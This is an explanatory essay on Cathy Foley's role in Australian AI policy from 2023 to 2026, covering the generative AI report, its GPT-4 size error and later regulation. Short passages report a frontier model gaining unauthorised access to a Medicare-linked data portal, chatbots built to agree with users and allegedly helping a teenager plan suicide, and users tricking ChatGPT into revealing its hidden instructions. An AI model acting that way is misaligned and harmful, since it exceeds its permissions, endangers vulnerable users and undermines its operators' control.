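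Foley used genetically modified food as her example of what happens when trust fails. The comparison with AI is slightly awkward, because scientists broadly agree that the approved foods are safe to eat, and many of them see the public's distrust as a mistake that better communication might have prevented. In Melbourne, Foley had described uses of AI that people would be right to distrust, and explaining those uses more clearly would not make them fairer.

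OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In January 2023, at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos, Foley told the Australian Financial Review that a private company had produced a technology that people were adopting very fast, and "we haven't been ready for it". Van Leeuwen (2023) published her remarks on 30 January in *Chief scientist warns government to get on top of ChatGPT quickly*. According to Public Spectrum's summary of the article, *Chief scientist warns government on ChatGPT*, she thought the government could catch up with the help of the eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online harm, and the Human Rights Commission's work on AI. She also wanted companies to have a separate group, "almost like a red team", to work out the safety limits of a technology, because the researchers developing it would be too excited to do this themselves.

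Foley expected the government to ask her for a report. She said that when ministers had a question, she got the best researchers to answer it in "1500 words flat", without telling the government what to do.

### Who wrote the report

The request came within weeks. Capital Brief's *How ChatGPT set off alarm bells inside the Albanese government* (2023) reported on emails, obtained under freedom of information law, in which the industry department sent Ed Husic a brief marked "Urgent" in February. The brief called for a "rapid response" on ChatGPT and mentioned press coverage of job losses and cheating at universities. Foley's interview may have helped, but the department had many other reasons to act.

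That month, Husic asked the National Science and Technology Council for a rapid response information report on two questions. The first was what opportunities and risks large language models, and similar models that also handle images or sound, would bring over the next two, five and ten years. The second was how other advanced economies had responded since ChatGPT's launch. It was odd to ask the second question so early, because ChatGPT was about three months old and few governments had done anything yet.

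The Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA) organised the work with three of its member academies, including ATSE, which Foley now leads. The lead authors were Genevieve Bell of the Australian National University, Jean Burgess of Queensland University of Technology, Julian Thomas of RMIT University and Shazia Sadiq of the University of Queensland. Sadiq is a computer scientist, but Bell is an anthropologist and Burgess and Thomas study media, which may explain why so much of the report is about society. Dela Cruz (2023), in *Generative AI*, counted 24 expert contributors and seven peer reviewers. Bell, Burgess and colleagues (2023) delivered the report on 24 March, at most seven weeks after the request. The Office of the Chief Scientist published it on 1 June, the same day as a government discussion paper on AI.

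Foley did not write the report. She was executive officer of the council that commissioned it, and it carries a disclaimer that it does not represent her views. Many people still credited her with it. The opposition Coalition welcomed it as the Chief Scientist's report in *AI likely to have profound consequences for Australia* (2023). The library catalogue at Bell's university lists the Office of the Chief Scientist as the author.

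Reports in this series typically make no recommendations, and this one proposed no new law or regulator. The academies were freer to give opinions in their own statement, published the same day, in which ATSE (2023) urged Australia to "engage proactively and passionately" with generative AI. Burgess told Dela Cruz it was "incredibly gratifying" that the work had informed the government's approach to regulation.

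### How a language model works

Much of the report is an explanation of the technology for people who had perhaps used ChatGPT but did not know what was behind it. A large language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. The probability it gives a whole passage is the product of these steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

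Here x₁ is the first token, and P(x₂ | x₁) is the probability of the second token given the first. To write an answer, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. Suppose the training text contains "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.2 after the first five words. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, which is 1.61 here. Training changes the parameters slightly to lower the penalty. If the probability rises to 0.9, the penalty drops to 0.11. Training repeats this step over billions of tokens.

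This first stage of training doesn't check whether sentences are true. If enough people on the internet wrote that Australia's capital was Sydney, the model would learn to give "Sydney" a high probability. It can also produce a plausible reference to a book that does not exist, because the title and author look like those of real books. Developers therefore usually train the model further, on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its answers.

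Bell and colleagues described six stages at which developers can manage risk. Broadly, a developer can remove material from the training data, change the model's behaviour with further training, or block certain requests and answers once the public is using it. Early decisions are difficult to undo, since nobody can easily remove the influence of one document from a trained model. A filter on answers is much quicker to change, but it mostly catches problems its designers thought of.

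### Risks, capacity and foreign rules

The report divided risks into three classes. Technical risks come from the system itself, for instance when it gives a wrong or biased answer. Contextual and social risks depend on where people use it. An error that does little harm in an answer about a film could kill somebody in an answer about the dose of a medicine. Systemic risks affect the economy or society as a whole, and can arise even if each use is harmless. For example, if most students get help from AI with their essays, employers may stop trusting degrees.

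This division is useful because each class needs a different remedy. A developer can reduce errors, but a hospital has to decide whether its doctors may rely on the answers, and only governments can do much about the effect on a whole labour market.

The report had very little about existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Some Australian politicians were already discussing it. In a February 2023 speech to parliament, *Artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, the government member Hill (2023) said that AI as capable as people across most tasks might pose risks serious enough to need "immediate attention", even though nobody knew when or whether it would arrive. Two days before the report was due, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Hundreds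 of researchers and executives signed a statement two days before the report was published, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

Husic had asked about risks over ten years, so a paragraph on why experts disagreed about the risk of extinction would have been within the brief, and it would have prepared him for the questions he was about to get. Bell and colleagues could fairly have replied that their job was to summarise evidence, and that there was far more evidence about bias and misinformation than about extinction.

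The authors judged that Australia's basic capacity in large language models was fairly weak, which seems right. GovTech Review's *CSIRO report maps sovereign capability to build 'foundational' AI tech* (2024) reported at least 125 foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. American developers had made 73 per cent of them and Chinese developers 15 per cent. Most of the developers were private companies. An Australian university could study or adapt these models, but it could not afford the chips to train a leading one. This gave some support to Foley's remarks in Singapore about the power of large firms.

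Bell made her own argument for acting early in remarks that Science & Technology Australia published. She compared the moment to the years between Tim Berners-Lee's paper on the web and Google's discovery of a way to make money from it, and asked what a regulator would do if it could have those years again. Foley had made much the same point about social media in 2021.

The report's comparison of foreign regulation was soon out of date. Within three weeks of the report's delivery, Italy's privacy regulator had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, Britain had published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators, and China had drafted rules for generative AI. The report became public seven weeks after that.

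### The 100 trillion parameters

The report's clearest mistake was about GPT-4, the model OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, ten days before Bell and colleagues finished. They wrote that it would have 100 trillion parameters, about 570 times as many as its predecessor GPT-3, but acknowledged in a footnote that nobody outside OpenAI knew the size. The figure was still in version 1.1, which they issued in June, more than two months after GPT-4 went on sale.

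The rumour goes back to August 2021, when Cerebras, an American chipmaker, announced a system that could in principle run a model with 120 trillion parameters. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, said in Wired's *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*, "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters." He added that it would not be ready for several years. Feldman had an obvious interest in persuading people that enormous models were coming, and he conceded that no model of that size existed to test his system on. The number may come partly from biology, since Cerebras's press release (2021) called the system "brain-scale" and noted that the human brain has around 100 trillion synapses.

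A blogger then repeated the claim as fact in September 2021, under a headline about GPT-4 being 500 times the size of GPT-3. He later apologised in The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*, writing that his article had drawn 100,000 readers and was for some time the only source besides Wired. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied the figure at an online meeting soon after the article appeared, and the blogger published a correction in April 2022. But after ChatGPT came out, pictures of a small dot labelled GPT-3 beside a huge circle labelled GPT-4 still spread across social media, and two of the posts drew five million views between them.

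Altman denied the figure again in January 2023, calling it "complete bullshit", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*. The Hindu covered the same interview. Bell and colleagues delivered their report two months later, so a quick search would have found the denial.

A rough calculation also makes 100 trillion parameters look implausible. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that a model makes the best use of a given amount of computing when it trains on about 20 tokens for each parameter. By that ratio, a model with 100 trillion parameters would need 2,000 trillion tokens, about 4,000 times GPT-3's entire training set. OpenAI could have trained on much less, but then it would have wasted most of the money it spent on making the model so large.

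OpenAI has never published the real figure. In a 2024 speech, Nvidia's chief executive mentioned a GPT model with 1.8 trillion parameters, and Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) noted that many people thought this was GPT-4. If so, the report's figure was about 55 times the real one.

The error does not damage the main conclusions, since Australia could train neither a model with 1.8 trillion parameters nor one with 100 trillion. It is still embarrassing, because the main value of these reports, as Foley had described them at Davos, is that a minister can rely on them. Seven reviewers missed a sentence that its own footnote contradicted, and it remained in the second version.

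### The other claims, as of December 2026

Bell and colleagues also told the government that language models "are not intelligent". They had good reason to say this in early 2023, when many users were treating ChatGPT as an oracle or a person. But the claim does not follow from how the models work. A system can't predict the next token of a new mathematical proof well unless something in its calculations keeps track of the mathematics.

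By late 2026 models could do this at the highest level. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026). If intelligence means the ability to solve hard and unfamiliar problems, the claim is now wrong, and this is the meaning that matters to a government planning for jobs or security. Someone who thinks intelligence requires consciousness can still deny that the models have it.

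The suggestion that the European Union's AI Act might leave out language models also turned out to be wrong, though it was less careless. The European Commission's 2021 draft classified AI systems by their intended use, and a language model has no single use. The member states had already added general-purpose AI to their version in December 2022, so the suggestion was a little out of date. However, France, Germany and Italy tried in November 2023 to replace binding rules for these models with codes of conduct, and they might have succeeded. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later. These include documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data, with stricter duties for the most powerful models.

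Bell and colleagues' warning that it was almost impossible to forecast the technology's opportunities over a decade has held up better. Forecasting even one year ahead has been hard. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects, and the best agent did acceptable work on 2.5 per cent of them. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

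The warning left Husic with little answer to his question about two, five and ten years. Without making a prediction, the paper could have described a slow and a fast case and listed signs that would show the government which one was happening, such as models finishing a day's work without help. That would have been more useful to a minister than a figure from someone who sells chips.

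## Public trust, guardrails and Australian AI policy, June 2023 to 2026

The government's June 2023 discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, asked whether existing laws could deal with the risks of AI or whether the country needed new ones. Ed Husic said it built on the generative AI report that the National Science and Technology Council commissioned. More than 500 people and organisations responded. Foley set out her own view in a short speech while the government was considering the responses.

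### Three conditions for trust

Foley spoke by video on 2 October 2023 to a meeting of engineering academy presidents in Kyoto. In *Building trust in AI*, she said that AI and quantum technology together would transform medicine and help scientists develop materials for clean energy. But she said people were worried about their jobs, the arts and elections, and she considered misinformation a threat even to "our shared understanding of reality". She thought the benefits would come only if governments and developers won public trust, which depended on diversity, privacy and transparency.

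She used "diversity" to mean that the digital world should reflect "who we really are", because skewed data and biased algorithms lead to bad results. More representative data works well for some problems. If a program that looks for skin cancer has learned almost entirely from photographs of pale skin, its developers can add photographs of darker skin. This approach works less well when the data record human decisions. If a company has promoted mostly men for twenty years, a model trained on an accurate record of its promotions may learn to prefer men. More complete data will not fix this, so somebody has to decide what a fair result would be.

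In Kyoto, Foley argued that privacy is part of how people learn, because a private life lets them make mistakes and think about them afterwards. A student who knows that a system is storing every failed draft may well stop experimenting. People usually defend privacy by pointing to what others could do with their information, as Foley had done in 2021 when she talked about insurers.

Transparency was meant to make developers accountable. Foley said that if people understood a system's inputs and design, they could put its answers in context and use their own judgement. Like the right she had claimed in 2021, transparency can conflict with privacy, because a developer that published all its training data would also publish any personal information in it.

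She added that nobody knows how ChatGPT works, but that "the inputs are known, and the instructions are known". The first claim is roughly right, as it is for deep learning in general, but the second is mostly wrong. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 did list five sources of training text, though two were collections of books that it did not identify. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, more than six months before Foley spoke, it would say only that it had used public data, such as text from the internet, and data licensed from other companies. It gave competition and safety as its reasons for withholding the rest.

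She may have used "instructions" to mean the general training method, which was public. But OpenAI did not publish the standing instructions it gave ChatGPT before each conversation, although users sometimes tricked the chatbot into repeating them.

The mistake matters because it hides how much her transparency condition would require. The inputs were not known, and a Senate committee on AI later concluded that companies would have to be forced to disclose them. Dudley-Nicholson (2024), in *Senate report on AI calls for copyright regulation*, reported that the committee wanted technology firms to reveal which copyright works they had used for training and to prove they had paid for them. Even full disclosure would be of limited use, because nobody can read trillions of words and a list of sources does not show whether a chatbot's medical advice is safe. Testing the chatbot is a better way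 to find that out.

The benefits of AI may also not have to wait for trust. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* cited research by ADP, a payroll company, which found that 44 per cent of Australian workers used AI several times a week but only 13 per cent expected it to improve their job responsibilities over the next year. Low expectations are not quite the same as distrust, and ADP sells software to employers, but many people seem to use AI without being convinced that it is good for them. Foley's argument is stronger where people can refuse, such as when a hospital asks to use their records.

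### The Q+A appearance

Foley discussed AI on the ABC's panel programme Q+A on 18 March 2024. TV Tonight's *Q+A* (2024) advertised the episode with the question "satan or saviour?" She had also appeared on a science special in August 2023 that included AI among its topics, according to TheTVDB's *Science, Space & Sport* (2023).

In March she said AI was one of the tools the world would need to tackle its big problems, and was already helping doctors detect cancer. The Women's Agenda headline *‘It’s not sentient, it’s not magic’* quotes Foley, although it also names another panellist, Nadia Lee, who runs a company that detects malicious images. Foley was reminding the audience that AI is a set of computer programs working on statistics. That is true, but programs that aren't sentient, such as computer viruses, can still be dangerous.

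The host, Patricia Karvelas, asked about the risk of AI becoming "smarter than us". Foley replied that people had to design AI with guardrails and agree on what they would and would not allow, as countries had done with treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

Those treaties are a mixed precedent. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme, and the convention still has no inspectors. Nuclear controls have worked better, partly because weapons-grade uranium is hard to make and hard to hide. AI falls between the two. Training a leading model takes a great many chips, which inspectors could count, but anyone who obtains the finished model can copy it. The analogy is also incomplete because weapons treaties restrict what governments do with weapons, which have no aims of their own, while Karvelas was asking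 about a system that might outwit the people in charge of it.

Foley's example of bias was screening software that rejects job applicants because of their gender or culture. She blamed this partly on how much of the technology came from a narrow group, "usually people who are males in Silicon Valley". She also worried about electricity, which she expected to limit AI's growth.

### Mandatory guardrails, proposed and dropped

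In January 2024 the government published an interim response to its consultation. It promised to consider mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings while leaving most low-risk uses alone, and it appointed a temporary group of experts to advise on the guardrails. Husic's department proposed ten guardrails in September 2024. An organisation that developed or used high-risk AI would have to test it, keep people in control of it, tell those affected that it was in use and give them a way to challenge the result.

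The department offered three ways to put the guardrails into law. Parliament could amend existing laws one at a time, pass a framework law for other laws to draw on, or pass a single AI Act covering the whole economy. The Senate committee preferred the single Act. Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) also recommended an explicit list of high-risk uses that included general-purpose models such as large language models.

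Foley had also called for guardrails and transparency, but so had many others by then, and there is no sign that the department got its list from her.

After Labor won the May 2025 election, Husic lost his ministry and Tim Ayres replaced him. Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI Safety Institute* noted that Husic kept arguing publicly for an AI Act. In August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing work on the guardrails until officials had checked existing law for gaps. The National AI Plan, published on 2 December 2025, did not include a dedicated AI law.

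The government created an AI Safety Institute instead, which Cyber Daily's *Albanese government to stand up new Australian AI Safety Institute* reported a week before the plan. In its April 2026 response to the Senate committee, the Australian Government (2026) said the institute would test the most advanced models and advise ministers and regulators, but would "not be a regulator". The institute has $29.8 million over four years, about a sixteenth of the federal government's investment in PsiQuantum, which Foley had supported.

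The same response gave the government's reasons for relying on existing law. Australia's laws on privacy, consumer protection, discrimination, workplace safety and online harm already applied to AI, and ministers could fix particular gaps as they appeared. This argument has some merit. Rejecting a job applicant because she is a woman is generally illegal whether a manager or a computer program makes the decision, and a separate AI Act might only add a second set of rules.

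Somebody usually has to complain, but an applicant may never learn that software rejected her. From 10 December 2026, a change to the Privacy Act will require the organisations it covers to say in their privacy policies which kinds of important decisions they have largely automated and what personal information they use. This is a small step towards the transparency Foley wanted, but the applicant still won't learn from these policies why she was rejected.

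The response was weaker on employment. It cited an official study that found only 4 per cent of Australian workers were in occupations highly exposed to automation, and that the largest effects were at least a decade away. The study was based on what GPT-4 could do, but that model was three years old when the government tabled the response, and newer models were far more capable.

### Toby Walsh's criticism

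Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI Institute at the University of New South Wales, was one of the 12 members of the temporary expert group. In a 2026 speech at the National Press Club, reported by Information Age, he said the government had ignored "almost all" of his advice, including to pass a dedicated law. He asked what made Australia so special that it could enjoy the benefits of AI without the kind of laws other countries were introducing.

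Walsh also criticised the government for abandoning a permanent advisory board. Officials had spent $188,000 choosing 12 nominees from 275 applicants before ministers dropped the idea in August 2025. He could not see why a government would turn down free and private advice from experts, and promised to give his own advice publicly from then on.

Walsh's first example of a harm that needed a new law was the sharing of deepfake nudes, or fake sexual images of real people. It supports his case only weakly, because Parliament dealt with these images in August 2024 by amending an existing law, the Criminal Code, which is how the government says it wants to handle AI. Chatbots that encourage suicidal or deluded users are a better example. Walsh described a lawsuit against OpenAI by the parents of Adam Raine, an American 16-year-old, who allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his death. He argued that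 companies design chatbots to agree with users so that they keep talking, and that Australia was about to repeat its mistakes with social media.

Foley had drawn the same lesson from social media in 2021, but she mostly talked about principles and public confidence, while Walsh named companies and demanded legislation. Some of this difference comes from their jobs, since a Chief Scientist who attacked her minister's policy at the Press Club would probably soon lose her position. Foley had also left office a year before the government dropped the law, so she never had to defend the decision.

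### Mandatory rules return in 2026

The government changed direction in stages during 2026. On 15 July, in *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese announced mandatory national standards for AI and a new Office of AI in his own department. The standards mainly covered data centres and copyright. Large new data centres would have to pay for their own grid connections, supply at least as much energy to the grid as they used, and use as little water as possible. Artists would control whether AI companies could train on their work, and at what price. Albanese still opposed trying to legislate for every risk, because Australia might then miss out on investment "altogether".

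Five days later the government listed its consumer safety priorities. According to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), these included privacy, AI in the workplace and a digital duty of care, meaning a legal duty on technology companies to prevent harm to their users. In August, state and territory leaders agreed at National Cabinet to help develop the data-centre standards. Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that month.

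The government announced mandatory rules for the most advanced AI models only after an incident involving one of them. OpenAI disclosed that in June a model had gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and in September the government ordered a rapid review. On 10 November, Albanese announced that companies with frontier models would have to let independent evaluators test them, keep them secure during development and use, and quickly report incidents to the government, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). A new regulator would be able to impose large penalties. The government also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider making companies report misaligned behaviour, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible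 for it.

A little over seven months earlier, the government had told the Senate that existing laws would remain the foundation of its approach. Those laws still cover most uses of AI, but none had given the government a regulator for frontier developers, which supports Walsh's view that ministers were relying on them too heavily. The incident also shows the limits of Foley's remark on Q+A, because a system can break into a government portal without being sentient.

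However, the November safeguards are much narrower than the 2024 guardrails. The earlier proposal would have applied to anyone who developed or used AI in a high-risk setting, very likely including employers that used the kind of biased screening software Foley described. The new rules apply only to the few companies that make the most powerful models. Discrimination and privacy law will still be the main laws that apply to those employers.

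Enforcement may also be awkward. Albanese argued in July that Australia could set the terms because AI companies needed its land and energy. A company that wants to build a data centre in New South Wales does need them, but a company can also train a model in Texas and sell it to Australians over the internet. Australia could then mainly threaten to fine the company or shut it out of a fairly small market, and shutting it out would also hurt the Australian firms that use the model.

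Brookes (2026), in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*, reported that the joint committee's deputy chair, Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why Walsh had not supplied the harder questions that Walsh said members should have asked Jason Kwon of OpenAI. In November the committee made more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business reported that the committee supported the planned regulator and wanted companies to pay for the creative work they trained on. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* added that the committee favoured more data centres, with some of their computing capacity reserved for Australian use.

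None of this is law yet. The government intends to pass the November safeguards in early 2027 as part of the AI standards legislation, according to Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*.

### Tony Haymet

Foley's successor, Tony Haymet, discussed AI when the government announced his appointment in January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that was much cheaper to run than its American rivals. Ikonomou quoted him in *Golden opportunity for Australia as AI charges ahead* as saying that Australians should not be afraid, and that the country had "a terrific governance regime" and would protect people from AI better than many other nations. He was also not worried about over-regulation.

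Foley had told the Kyoto meeting that Australia was well placed to build trust if it got the guardrails right, whereas Haymet seemed to think it largely had already. When he spoke, the government had proposed mandatory guardrails but had not passed any. But he was talking to reporters on his first day, so it would be unfair to treat his remarks as a considered position.

Foley and Haymet also disagreed about electricity. Foley had warned on Q+A that AI might leave too little energy for everything else, while Haymet thought Australia could sell AI that ran on its renewable power. The 2026 standards are an attempt to accommodate both views by encouraging data centres but requiring them to provide their own electricity supply. Haymet's view will look right if developers can build wind and solar farms as fast as they build data centres.

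### Foley since leaving office

Foley has since joined the CSIRO board and taken a post with a robotics manufacturing hub. Her most prominent job is President of ATSE, whose Fellows include many of the country's leading engineers and applied scientists. ATSE (2025) announced her election in August of that year, for a three-year term from 1 January 2026. She had been a Fellow for 17 years and served on ATSE's board.

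AI has not been prominent in what she has said since. ATSE's *Doing different to be different* (2025) advertised an oration in which she would ask why Australia, with such good research, did so poorly at turning it into complex industries. The country ranked 99th on Harvard's measure of economic complexity, which is higher for countries that export many different and sophisticated products. In her first message as President in the academy's magazine, *Impact* (2026), she promoted quantum technology as a new industry and listed the academy's submissions to government on subjects from water to tax. The list included data centres, but she did not mention AI itself. Her newspaper article that August was about the Elevate scholarships.

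The academy has been more active on AI than its President. It published a report on Australia's opportunities in AI in August 2025, before Foley became President. On 17 June 2026 it held a symposium in Sydney with Engineers Australia on AI's economic, social and ethical effects. The programme in ATSE's *The AI transition* (2026) lists Foley for the welcome and Walsh for the keynote address.

On 9 November 2026, the day before Albanese announced the new regulator, ATSE published her speech to its awards dinner. She told the guests that Australia's future depended on both its technologies and the people who would develop them.

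Foley is not known to have commented on humans losing control of advanced AI, although she may have discussed it at events that nobody transcribed. Her closest known comment is her answer to Karvelas about guardrails and treaties.
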